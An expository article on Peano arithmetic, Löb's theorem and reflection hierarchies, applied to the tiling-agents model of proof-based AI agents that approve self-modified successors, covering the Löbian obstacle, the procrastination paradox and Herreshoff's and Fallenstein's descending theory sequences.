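# Peano arithmetic and the problem of trusting successors in the tiling-agents model

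## Peano arithmetic and the stronger theories built on it

The tiling-agents model is a mathematical model of an AI that acts only on what it can prove and can build other AIs, including later versions of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, set it out in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They asked when such an agent could approve a successor built like itself. They offered the model as a simple formal setting for a conceptual problem, not as a design for an AI or a claim that AI will be blocked. Because the successor will also act on proofs, the parent has to conclude that whatever the successor proves is true before approving it. The parent therefore needs a theory that can express statements about proofs. The arithmetic of whole numbers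 is such a theory, and logicians have known since the 1930s that a theory of this kind can prove little about its own reliability.

### Proofs as numbers

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few axioms give the basic rules for "plus one", addition and multiplication. The rest are induction axioms, one for each formula φ(x): if φ holds of 0, and holds of n+1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. PA is a first-order theory, so "for every" and "there is" range over numbers, not sets of numbers. It has infinitely many axioms, but a computer can check whether a given formula is one of them.

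Coding turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. It assigns a number to each symbol, to each formula (a finite string of symbols), and to each finite list of formulas, which includes every proof. Frittaion (2024), in *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic*, defines "y is a proof of x in the theory T" to mean that y codes a sequence that ends in x, where each entry is a logical axiom, an axiom of T, or the result of applying a rule of logic to earlier entries. Checking this takes a finite calculation, which PA can reproduce. "x is provable in T" then means that some such y exists.

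The notation □φ abbreviates the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "T proves φ", and ⊥ stands for a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1. The sentence Con(T), "T is consistent", is "not □⊥", which means that no number codes a proof of ⊥ from the axioms of T.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list and that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. No such theory proves its own consistency (Walsh 2020, *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*). PA therefore does not prove Con(PA), unless PA is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything.

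Löb's theorem is a sharper relative. Gödel had worked with sentences equivalent to their own unprovability, and in 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case: is a sentence equivalent to its own *provability* provable? Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, recounts what happened next. Georg Kreisel showed in 1953 that the answer depends on how one writes "provable" in arithmetic, and constructed one formula that makes such sentences provable and another that leaves them undecided. In 1955 Martin Löb settled the matter for Gödel's own formula: Henkin's sentence is provable. The general result behind that answer is:

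If T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ.

PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only for those φ that it already proves. This is odd at first, because the statement looks like the least one could ask of a theory one believes, and one might expect PA to prove it for every φ.

The proof needs three properties of the box, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- (A) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
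- (B) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- (C) T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself, which Gödel's coding makes possible. By the diagonal lemma, for any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to "my own code number has this property". Applying the lemma to the property "if the sentence with this code is provable, then φ" gives a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ).

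Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines.

1. L → (□L → φ), which is one half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), by (A) from line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by (B) from line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by (B) again, applied to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. □L → □□L, by (C).
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ.
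8. L, because line 7 is the other side of the equivalence that defines L.
9. □L, by (A) from line 8.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 7. By then T has proved that if L is provable, so is φ, and the assumption allows the step from "φ is provable" to φ itself. Bailitis has checked the theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, using a provability formula that Lawrence Paulson had already built there.

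Gödel's second theorem is the case φ = ⊥ of Löb's theorem. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to Con(T), so if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥. The Löbian obstacle for agents comes from applying Löb's theorem to a successor that reasons in its parent's own theory.

### Two ways to strengthen PA

Anyone who relies on PA presumably also thinks that what PA proves is true, and *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) finds it natural to accept the second once one has accepted the first. PA does not prove it, so it has to come in as a new axiom or set of axioms. There are two common ways to do this, and people often confuse them. (From here on the box means provability in PA.)

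The theory PA+Con(PA) has one extra axiom, the sentence Con(PA). The theory PA+1 has infinitely many, one for each formula φ(x):

For every n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n).

These axioms form the soundness schema for PA. Logicians call it a reflection principle, and they call this form, in which each axiom begins with "for every n", uniform reflection. PA+1 contains PA+Con(PA), since the axiom for the formula 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(PA).

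Con(PA) is enough to give soundness for one important class of statements, the Π1 statements. A Π1 statement has the form "every number n passes the check C", where a computer can complete C for each n. "At no time step does the bad event occur" is Π1 if a computer can work out what happens at each step, and Con(PA) is Π1 too. Suppose that PA proves a false Π1 statement φ. Then some number fails the check. The failure is a finite calculation, so PA can carry it out and prove "not φ". PA then proves both φ and "not φ", which contradicts Con(PA). This argument can be carried out in PA+Con(PA), so that theory proves □φ → φ for every Π1 statement φ. The step is standard. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) uses it without further comment, and Beklemishev's *Reflection algebras and conservativity spectra* (2023) treats Con(T) as the lowest in a scale of reflection principles.

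The argument fails for claims that something exists. If "some number passes the check" is false, no single calculation can refute it, because every number would have to be checked. A consistent theory can therefore prove a false existence claim. For example, if PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem so is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory proves that some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1, although no such number exists.

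That example also shows a simple difference between the two strengthened theories. One axiom of PA+1 is that if PA proves "not Con(PA)", then not Con(PA). Its contrapositive is that if Con(PA), then PA does not prove "not Con(PA)", or equivalently, PA+Con(PA) is consistent. PA+1 proves Con(PA), so it also proves that PA+Con(PA) is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA+Con(PA) cannot prove this. Repeating the argument shows that PA+1 also proves the consistency of PA with that new statement added, and so on for any finite number of rounds.

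### What PA+1 proves about Goodstein sequences

Consistency statements are rather artificial as statements of arithmetic. R. L. Goodstein gave a more natural example, which Kirby and Paris made famous in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* (1982). We write a number as a sum of powers of 2, write the exponents as sums of powers of 2, and so on until only 2s and 1s remain, so that 266 becomes 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2. We then replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. Next we write the result in base 3, including the exponents, replace every 3 with 4 and subtract 1. We continue with 4 and 5, then 5 and 6, and so on.

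The sequence starting at 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one starting at 4 goes 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and keeps growing for a very long time. The one starting at 266 has a second term of about 10^38 and a third of about 10^616. Goodstein proved in 1944 that every one of these sequences eventually reaches 0. The one starting at 4 first reaches 0 at step 3 × 2^402653211 − 3, a number with more than 121 million digits.

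The proof uses ordinals, which continue counting past the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2, … come ω, ω+1, ω+2, …, then ω·2, and later ω^2, ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal beyond all such towers is ε0. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) gives the argument in a few lines. Replacing the current base with ω at each stage turns each number into an ordinal. The sequence from 3 becomes ω+1, ω, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the one from 4 starts at ω^ω and continues with ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, because the old and new bases are both replaced with ω, but subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals therefore decrease at every stage, even though the numbers may grow enormously. Since the ordinals can't decrease forever, the sequence must stop, and it can stop only at 0.

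Ordinals below ε0 have finite notations, so PA can reason about them. Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA proves induction up to each fixed ordinal below ε0. PA cannot prove induction up to ε0 itself, because that would give a proof of Con(PA). Each Goodstein sequence stays below some fixed ordinal under ε0, but no single such ordinal works for every starting point. Kirby and Paris showed that PA cannot prove that all the sequences reach 0. Goodstein had come close to such a result himself. According to Rathjen, Goodstein's manuscript claimed that his theorem was unprovable in number theory, but he removed the claim after the referee, Paul Bernays, pointed out that this version of the theorem, about arbitrary sequences of bases, could not be expressed in the system.

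Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft uses Goodstein sequences to illustrate what PA+1 adds, and says that its authors had not checked the claim that PA+1 proves they all reach 0. The claim is correct. For each starting number m, PA proves that the sequence from m reaches 0, by induction up to an ordinal large enough for m. These proofs follow one recipe, and PA can verify that the recipe works. So PA proves:

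For every m, PA proves that the sequence from m reaches 0.

We can't justify this line by saying that PA can run each sequence and write down the calculation, because that assumes the run ends. Freund (2016) makes the same point in *Slow Reflection* about a closely related fast-growing function, and uses Gentzen's induction instead. Given this line, PA+1 needs one axiom of the soundness schema, the one for "the sequence from x reaches 0", to delete the words "PA proves that" and obtain Goodstein's theorem. *The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019) notes that a rule permitting this deletion for every formula is equivalent to the full schema.

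PA+Con(PA), on the other hand, is too weak to prove Goodstein's theorem. In *Re: Goodstein's Theorem and Pi^1_1 comprehension*, a post to a logicians' mailing list, Taranovsky (2006) states that, over a weak base theory, the theorem is equivalent to the following principle: if PA proves that some number passes a check a computer can complete, then such a number exists. "Not Con(PA)" is a claim of this kind, and the derivation of the consistency of PA+Con(PA) required only that this claim be true if PA proves it. If PA+Con(PA) proved Goodstein's theorem, it would therefore prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

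More axioms like Con(PA) would not help either. *Some Problems in Logic* (2019) records that the Paris–Harrington statement, another well-known truth that PA cannot prove, stays unprovable even when all true Π1 statements are added to PA. The same is true of Goodstein's theorem. Kirby and Paris cite a related statement, about certain large finite sets of numbers, that is equivalent in PA to the consistency of PA with all true Π1 statements added. *Reflection algebras for theories of iterated truth definitions* (Beklemishev, 2020) gives the general pattern, which relates soundness for a class of formulas to consistency with a matching set of true sentences that grows as the class gets higher.

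This is why the "for every n" in the soundness schema matters. A weaker schema has an axiom □φ → φ only for sentences φ with no free variables. Everything it adds to PA already follows from PA and true Π1 statements, by a result of Solomon Feferman that Frittaion reports, so it does not prove Goodstein's theorem. PA+1 is also stronger than PA with Goodstein's theorem added. When formulas are sorted by how often they alternate between "for every" and "there is", soundness for each level does not prove soundness for the next, a result of Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that Freund extends.

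### The hierarchy T, T+1, T+2, …

The step from PA to PA+1 works for other theories too. For a theory T, T+1 is T with the soundness schema for T added, T+2 is T+1 with the soundness schema for T+1 added, and so on. One step can greatly strengthen a theory. Kreisel and Lévy showed that primitive recursive arithmetic, which has only a restricted form of induction and is much weaker than PA, becomes exactly PA when its soundness schema is added.

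T+ω is the union of all the finite levels. Because a proof has finitely many lines, any proof in T+ω is already a proof in some T+n. T+ω contains the soundness schema for each T+n, but like any other consistent theory of this kind, it does not prove its own soundness schema, by Löb's theorem. T+(ω+1) adds that schema, and the construction continues along the ordinals, adding a new schema at each successor step and taking a union at each limit. Frittaion notes that the construction requires ordinals with notations a computer can handle.

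Ordinals also measure a theory's strength. Informally, the proof-theoretic ordinal of T is the least ordinal α such that, in Walsh's words, "induction along α suffices to prove the consistency of T". For PA it is ε0. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) derives a form of induction up to ε0 from a fragment of the soundness schema for PA, so PA+1 proves induction further along the ordinals than PA does. Adding Con(PA) is a different kind of step, and PA+Con(PA) should not be counted in the same sequence of theories as PA+1. Freund uses a weakened "slow" notion of consistency to fit a strictly increasing series of theories between PA and PA+Con(PA), so even adding Con(PA) is not the smallest possible step.

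A second sequence of theories comes from repeatedly adding consistency statements to PA, as Alan Turing first proposed. Feferman determined what both sequences prove when extended along every computable ordinal notation. Repeated consistency statements yield exactly what follows from PA and the true Π1 statements. That excludes Goodstein's theorem, which is provable after adding just one soundness schema to PA. Repeated soundness schemas yield every true sentence of arithmetic. This doesn't escape incompleteness, because an ordinal notation can encode the answer to a hard question, and one must then know the answer to recognize that the notation is valid. Walsh raises this objection to a similar theorem of Kreisel, Shoenfield and Wang on transfinite induction, and it applies here as well.

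## How an agent approves a successor, and why each must reason in a weaker theory

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, a parent agent, A1, can build a successor, A0. Both are supposed to bring about the same state of affairs, the goal G. If A0 never acts, the result is a default outcome, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff assume is harmless. An agent may take an action only if it has proved that the action leads to G or to the default. Building A0 is itself an action, so A1 needs such a proof first.

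The rule includes the default because A1 can't guarantee that A0 will achieve anything. A0 might never find a useful action that it can prove safe. Approval therefore guarantees only that A0 does no harm, so a successor that never acts would also pass.

### Actions the parent cannot foresee

The simplest way to check a successor would be to work out what it will do in every situation. The standard technique for this, backward induction, starts from the last decision, finds the best action there for each possible history, and works back one decision at a time. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* objects that a parent able to do this would already know all its successor's actions, so the successor would be no smarter than the parent. MIRI's *New report*, which announced a 2015 paper on the subject, calls this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 emphasized how hard it is for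 people to predict what a machine smarter than themselves will do.

One can still know something useful about such a machine. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations and could conclude from this that it was trying to win and was competent at it. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the AI alignment and mathematics website Arbital, uses this example to introduce the problem of reasoning about an agent, including oneself, whose exact actions one cannot predict. The article also describes a chess player who decides to think for another minute because she expects the extra thoughts to help, though she doesn't know what they will be.

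In the tiling-agents model, the principle means that A1 may refer to A0's actions only in general statements that begin "for every action", such as "for every action b, if A0 does b, then A0 has proved that b is safe". A1 may not predict that A0 will take a particular action and then check that action. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff chose this restriction, which logic does not require, because a proof that depended on predicting A0 would leave out the difficulty they wanted to study.

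### The approval proof

Let T be the parent's theory and T′ the successor's. For any action b that A0 could take, "b is safe" is short for "if A0 does b, then G or the default results". A1 argues in T that if it builds A0, the following holds:

1. For every action b, if A0 does b, then T′ proves that b is safe.
2. For every action b, if T′ proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So for every action b, if A0 does b, then G or the default results.
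4. If A0 does nothing, the default results.
5. So G or the default results.

A1 must prove line 5 before it can build A0. Line 1 comes from A0's program, which allows no action without a valid proof, and line 4 is an assumption about the environment.

Line 2 needs the soundness schema for T′ because A1 can learn from A0's program only which proofs A0 requires, not whether their conclusions are true. If numbers encode the actions, line 2 is the schema's axiom for the formula "action x is safe". This axiom applies to every x, so A1 can cover all of A0's possible actions without naming any of them.

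### Two registers

For some goals, A1 can derive line 2 from much less than the full schema. In an example from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, an agent can enter numbers in two registers. It earns $20 if the numbers sum to 8 and multiply to 12, earns $0 if it enters nothing, and loses $1000 if it enters anything else. G is earning $20, and the default is earning $0. Suppose A0 reasons in PA and A1 in PA+Con(PA).

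A1 can then rule out a wrong entry. Imagine that A0 enters 3 and 5. By line 1, PA proves that if A0 enters 3 and 5, it earns $20 or $0. But PA can also retrace A0's calculation up to the entry, and can work out that 3 × 5 is 15. PA therefore also proves that A0 enters 3 and 5 and loses $1000. These two results contradict each other, and Con(PA) excludes contradictions. The same argument works for every wrong pair, so A1 can conclude that A0 will enter a correct pair or nothing. At no point does A1 need to know that the correct numbers are 2 and 6. (In so small a case it could easily find them, but then it would have no use for a successor.)

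Con(PA) is enough here because a computer can check whether A0's entry is safe, which makes the claim a simple kind of Π1 statement.

Suppose a grandparent, A2, wants to build A1. It must rule out contradictions in A1's theory, so it needs the axiom Con(PA+Con(PA)). A great-grandparent needs the consistency of A2's theory, and so on. PA+1 proves every consistency statement in this series, so an ancestor that reasons in PA+1 can approve a first successor at any finite height. After that, each agent must still build a successor with a weaker theory than its own.

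Consistency is not enough when the goal is for something to happen eventually. Suppose the goal is for a button to be pressed at some time, and A0 reasons in PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". PA+Con(PA) proves that this theory is consistent. A0 could connect the button to a computer that searches through all PA-proofs and presses the button when it finds a proof of 0 = 1. A0's theory proves that the search will succeed, so A0 would conclude that it had met the goal, but the search would run forever. A parent that checked only for consistency would approve this successor, and the soundness schema is there to exclude it.

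### Comparing an action with a fallback

Most decisions involve comparing actions, often with uncertain outcomes. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares rebuilt the approval proof for an agent that makes such decisions. The agent's design is close to that of the Gödel machine, an earlier proposal for a program that rewrites itself. The agent makes an observation o and then chooses an action a. The function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility of that choice as a value between 0 and 1.

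The agent's two main parts are a fallback policy, which assigns a default action to each observation, and a suggester, which looks for a better action. The default could simply be "do nothing". The suggester may be very clever, but nobody has to trust it. It must supply a proof in T that its suggestion has at least as much expected utility as the fallback action. The agent checks the proof and carries out the suggestion if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback action. Anyone who believes what T proves can conclude that this suggester-verifier agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

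Suppose that action a replaces the agent with a new suggester-verifier agent, which checks proofs in T′ and has its own suggester and fallback policy. Write π′(o′) for what the new agent does after its observation o′. Then

EU(o, a) = P(∗)·U∗ + Σ P(o′)·EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

The sum runs over the possible next observations, each weighted by its probability P(o′), and EU′ is the expected utility at the next step. The first term allows for the chance that the new agent's behaviour stops fitting the pattern of observing and then acting on the observation. T must prove this equation, and must also prove that the right-hand side would be at least as large as the old agent's fallback utility if the new agent always used its own fallback policy.

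The old agent must still prove that the new agent never does worse than its fallback policy. T can prove from the new agent's source code that, for every o′, either π′(o′) is the fallback action or T′ proves that π′(o′) is at least as good. Applying the soundness schema for T′ removes "T′ proves that" from this statement, which gives the old agent the proof it needs to approve the rewrite. Probabilities and utilities make the proof longer, but it depends on the same axiom as line 2 of the simpler version.

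### When parent and successor share a theory

If the successor reasons in the same theory as the agent, then T′ = T, and line 2 requires T to contain its own soundness schema.

We can write down a theory like that because the diagonal lemma lets axioms refer to the theory they belong to. Fallenstein and Soares consider such an extension of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. By Löb's theorem, though, it proves every statement, so it is inconsistent. In the register example, T would prove that it is safe to enter 3 and 5. Fallenstein and Soares point out that in the suggester-verifier version, T would prove that the new fallback policy is the worst possible, since every action would be at least as good.

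Now let T be ZFC without any added schema. ZFC is presumably consistent, but the argument no longer has line 2. By Löb's theorem, ZFC proves "if ZFC proves that b is safe, then b is safe" only for those actions b that it already proves safe. A1 could still approve A0 by checking in advance every action that A0 might take, but the Vingean principle rules that out. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a 2015 MIRI workshop, similarly states that the agent apparently can't trust its future self to prove actions safe without predicting which action it will take. The Löbian obstacle is that a proof-based agent cannot use the direct argument to approve a successor that reasons in the agent's own theory.

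The people who build the agent don't have this problem. In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), Fallenstein observes that they trust the agent's theory, since otherwise they would have given it a different one. They can therefore go from "it has proved that this leads to a good outcome" to "this leads to a good outcome", but the agent itself can't use this argument.

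The builders could get rid of line 2 by telling A1 to accept any successor that acts only on proofs in T, but A1 would then approve successors because of their design rather than what they will bring about. It would also have no way to judge a successor with a different theory, even a better one.

The obstacle also affects whether an agent can trust itself. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem, writes the result in a notebook, and reads it a week later. The agent can work out that it must have proved the theorem, but it can't conclude that the theorem is true. *Vingean Reflection* also says that most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would want to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe in the future.

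A shorter argument reaches the same obstacle without mentioning soundness. Sevilla Molina (2016), in *Löbstacle*, another Arbital page, considers a reasoner, D1, that would become a stronger reasoner, D2, by adding axioms to its theory. Contradictory axioms would let D2 prove anything, so D1 must first prove that D2 is consistent. But D2 has all of D1's axioms, so if D2 is consistent, D1 is too, and D1 can prove this implication if its theory includes PA. D1 would then have proved its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent.

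This argument requires less of the parent than the approval proof does, so it also covers goals like the one in the register example, for which consistency was enough. Sevilla Molina concludes that the AI will build only strictly weaker successors. That is right if "weaker" refers to which theories can prove which others consistent, but a successor can still prove statements that its parent cannot. For example, PA+Con(PA) proves that PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, even though that theory proves a statement that PA+Con(PA) does not.

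### The procrastination paradox

An example from Fallenstein and Soares suggests that the obstacle Gödel's theorem poses to full self-trust is more than a technicality of formal proofs. An agent's goal is to have a button pressed, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step, with the same source code.

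The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed later anyway. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way and that there is no harm in waiting, so it waits. At the next step nothing has changed, so it waits again, and it never presses the button.

The suggester-verifier design reproduces this reasoning exactly. Pressing is the fallback action and has utility 1. Waiting has the utility of the same agent's next choice, which will be either pressing or an action that T proves is at least as good. Because T has a soundness schema for itself, it can prove that the next choice really is at least as good as pressing, and therefore that waiting is too. The agent accepts this proof at every step.

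At each step, the agent relies on a later step to do the work, and no step has to be the last. This reasoning requires only that the agent trust its later self enough, so Fallenstein and Soares expect the problem to arise outside formal logic too. They report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, has the problem in almost the same form.

An agent that reasons in plain ZFC can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing the button, so it takes the fallback action and presses it. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. ZFC lacks the axiom an agent would need to make a harmless rewrite, and the lack of that axiom also stops the agent from putting off its task forever.

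### The descent

The direct approval proof works if the parent's theory contains the soundness schema for a weaker theory, and the hierarchy T, T+1, T+2, … provides such pairs. Fallenstein and Soares start theirs with ZFC, which they call T0, and number the levels above it T1, T2 and so on. All these theories are consistent if ZFC remains consistent with an added axiom that a certain very large infinite number exists, an assumption logicians often make. An agent that reasons in T7 can approve a successor that reasons in T6, which can approve one in T5, and so on until, after seven rewrites, the agent reasons in T0 and can't approve another successor by the same argument.

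Starting at T+ω only delays the descent to T. An agent there can approve a successor at T+n for any finite n, because its theory contains the soundness schema for every finite level. But once it chooses n, the chain reaches T after at most n more rewrites. Higher starting points allow more such choices. For example, an agent at T+(ω·2) drops to some T+(ω+n), and its successors can step down to T+ω before one of them has to choose a finite level. But the ordinal gets smaller at each rewrite, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must be finite, so every such chain ends. Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 for the same reason.

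This limit is not severe in practice. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Fallenstein speaks of an AI that keeps its goals through billions of rewrites, and a chain that starts at T+n with n equal to a trillion would be long enough for that. It is still unsatisfying that every agent has to give its successor a weaker theory, however strong its own is.

The weaker theory can also prevent the successor from taking a safe action that its parent could take. Suppose that a machine computes the Goodstein sequence from any starting number a user enters, and that an agent may switch the machine on only if the agent can prove that every run will finish. A parent that reasons in PA+1 can prove this and switch on the machine. Its successor, reasoning in PA, can't prove it and has to leave the machine off, although both agents have the same goal and the machine is safe.

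The descent does prevent endless procrastination. If each agent that waits hands the button to a successor one level down, the agents from T7 to T1 can all put off pressing it, because each can prove that the next one's choice will be good enough. The agent at T0 has no such proof, so it presses the button. If the chain of successors never ended, something else would have to ensure that one of them pressed it.

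## Constructions that let the chain of successors continue

In the hierarchy T, T+1, T+2, …, each theory is built on the ones below it. Every handover goes down at least one step, so every chain is finite. If each theory were instead built on the next one in the sequence, there would be no lowest theory, and a chain could continue forever.

### Herreshoff's endless sequence

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to let the chain of successors continue. The obvious attempt is a sequence of theories N(0), N(1), N(2), … in which N(n) consists of PA and the soundness schema for N(n+1). An agent that reasons in N(0) could then approve a successor that reasons in N(1), which could approve one in N(2), and so on. The definition looks circular, because the axioms of N(0) refer to those of N(1), which refer to those of N(2). Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a result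 by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein, from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind.

Unfortunately, every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. Let A be the statement "at least one of the theories N(n) is consistent", and add it to PA. In PA+A we can argue as follows. Some N(n) is consistent. It proves that N(n+1) is consistent, so it proves A. It also contains PA, so it proves everything that PA+A proves, and PA+A must therefore be consistent. Since PA+A proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. So PA refutes A, which means it proves that every N(n) is inconsistent. Each N(n) contains PA, so it proves that N(n+1) is inconsistent. But N(n) also proves that N(n+1) is consistent, so N(n) is itself inconsistent.

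The argument relies on PA being able to prove a general statement: for every n, N(n) proves the consistency of N(n+1). Herreshoff's repair keeps every instance of this statement true but makes the general statement unprovable in PA. The repaired theory H(n) consists of PA and one axiom for each formula φ(x):

If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then for every x, if H(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x).

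For any particular n, a computer can check whether n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the set theory ZFC without the axiom of choice. If ZF is consistent, no n does, and PA can verify this for each n separately, so H(n) proves the whole soundness schema for H(n+1). But PA cannot prove Con(ZF), the statement that no n encodes such a proof.

The consistency proof begins inside ZF. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. PA can check that n does so, so the extra axioms of H(n) add nothing, and H(n) is equivalent to PA. Then H(n−1) is equivalent to PA+1, H(n−2) to PA+2, and so on down to H(0), which is equivalent to PA+n. ZF proves that all these theories are consistent by showing that their axioms are true of the natural numbers. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then H(0) is consistent, or equivalently, that if H(0) is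 inconsistent, then ZF is consistent.

The rest of the argument takes place outside ZF. If H(0) were inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency. That is impossible if ZF is consistent, so in that case H(0) is consistent. The later theories are then consistent too, because H(n) proves that H(n+1) is consistent and could also verify any contradiction in H(n+1).

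Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, had already studied a sequence like this, in which each theory claims the soundness of the next, and called the theories "thoroughly ungrounded". Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, reconstruct Visser's sequence with almost the same condition on ZF and the same consistency proof.

### What Herreshoff's agents can do, and what they get wrong

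Each agent has the full soundness schema for its successor's theory, so the approval proof works for any goal and at every handover. This qualifies the common summary that an agent can build only strictly weaker successors, because the theories can keep getting weaker forever without preventing approval. H(n+1) is weaker than H(n) because H(n) proves everything that H(n+1) does, and also that H(n+1) is consistent. But the millionth theory still contains a soundness schema for the next one, so the agent that uses it can approve a successor as easily as the first agent could.

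The later theories are useful even though H(0) already proves everything they prove, because an agent using H(0) can approve a successor that uses H(1) but not one that uses H(0). If the existence of a stronger theory were a reason not to use a weaker one, it would rule out H(0) as well, since H(0) with Con(H(0)) added is stronger still.

The price is that every H(n) proves something false, namely that ZF is inconsistent (assuming, as almost all mathematicians do, that it isn't). This follows from Löb's theorem. Let X be the statement "for every n, H(n) proves that ZF is inconsistent". We can show in PA that if PA proves X, then X is true:

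1. Suppose that PA proves X, and take any n.
2. If n encodes a contradiction in ZF, then H(n) can check it and so proves that ZF is inconsistent.
3. If n does not, then H(n) has the soundness schema for H(n+1). Since H(n) contains PA, it proves X, and in particular it proves that H(n+1) proves that ZF is inconsistent. By the schema, H(n) then proves that ZF is inconsistent.
4. So H(n) proves it in either case, which gives X.

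By Löb's theorem, PA proves X outright.

The agents therefore believe that some number m encodes a contradiction in ZF. At that point the theory would be plain PA, and the agent using it could not approve another successor in the same way. So each agent expects the chain to end, though it can't say where. But every number it checks turns out not to encode a contradiction, and the chain continues.

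This mistake can affect what the agents do. A parent would approve the useless button-pressing machine described earlier if the machine searched for a contradiction in ZF. The agents can also fall into the procrastination paradox without any such machine, because each can prove that its successor will make sure the button is pressed. Agents with sound theories can't put off pressing the button forever, because the first agent waits only if its theory proves that the button will be pressed, and a sound theory proves only true statements.

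### A sound sequence for Π1 goals

At the same 2013 workshop, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found a sequence without false theorems. As described by Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, the theory F(n) adds just one axiom to PA:

If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then F(n+1) is consistent.

The consistency proof is nearly the same as before. If ZFC were inconsistent, the theories would become PA, PA+Con(PA), PA+Con(PA+Con(PA)), and so on back to F(0). ZFC proves that these are all consistent. But this time consistency is enough to show that the theories are sound, because the one axiom that F(n) adds to PA is true if F(n+1) is consistent.

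The trick doesn't require ZFC. Fallenstein remarks that the condition can refer to contradictions in F(0) itself. PA then proves that if F(0) were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to one of the theories obtained from PA by adding consistency statements finitely many times. Anyone who believes that those theories are consistent should therefore accept the whole sequence.

If F(n+1) is consistent, the Π1 statements it proves are true, but its existence claims may be false. An agent can therefore approve an endless line of successors if its goal is that the world is never destroyed, provided a computer can work out what happens up to any given time. It can't if its goal is for a button to be pressed eventually. No agent in the line needs to believe that the line will end. But PA can't prove that every theory in the sequence proves the consistency of the next, so it can't prove in general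 that the line will continue.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximize utility. Suppose that each future time step t contributes a utility between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight γ_t, and that the weights have a finite sum. The agent must prove that the total for its chosen action is at least the total for its fallback action. A computer can't finish adding up either total, but the comparison is equivalent to the following statement, for all T and T′:

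(utility of the action up to step T) + (all the weight after step T) ≥ (utility of the fallback up to step T′).

The left side is an upper bound on the value of the action, because it counts utility after step T as perfect, and the right side is a lower bound on the value of the fallback, because it leaves out everything after step T′. If the utilities, the weights and the sum of the weights are computable rational numbers, a computer can check the inequality for any given T and T′, so the whole comparison is a Π1 statement. The goal "Press the button at some time, no matter when" doesn't fit this form, because no finite stretch of history limits how much utility is still to come.

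Measured by proof-theoretic ordinal, the successors eventually stop getting weaker. F(n) proves everything that F(n+1) does, so the ordinal can't rise along the sequence. Since ordinals can't decrease forever, all the theories from some point on have the same one. Fallenstein conjectured that they all have ε0, the ordinal of PA. A remark in Walsh's *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) supports this. On the most common definition, adding true statements of arithmetic to a theory doesn't change its ordinal. But that definition requires a language that can express well-foundedness, and the language of PA can't.

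### How far can trust go on forever?

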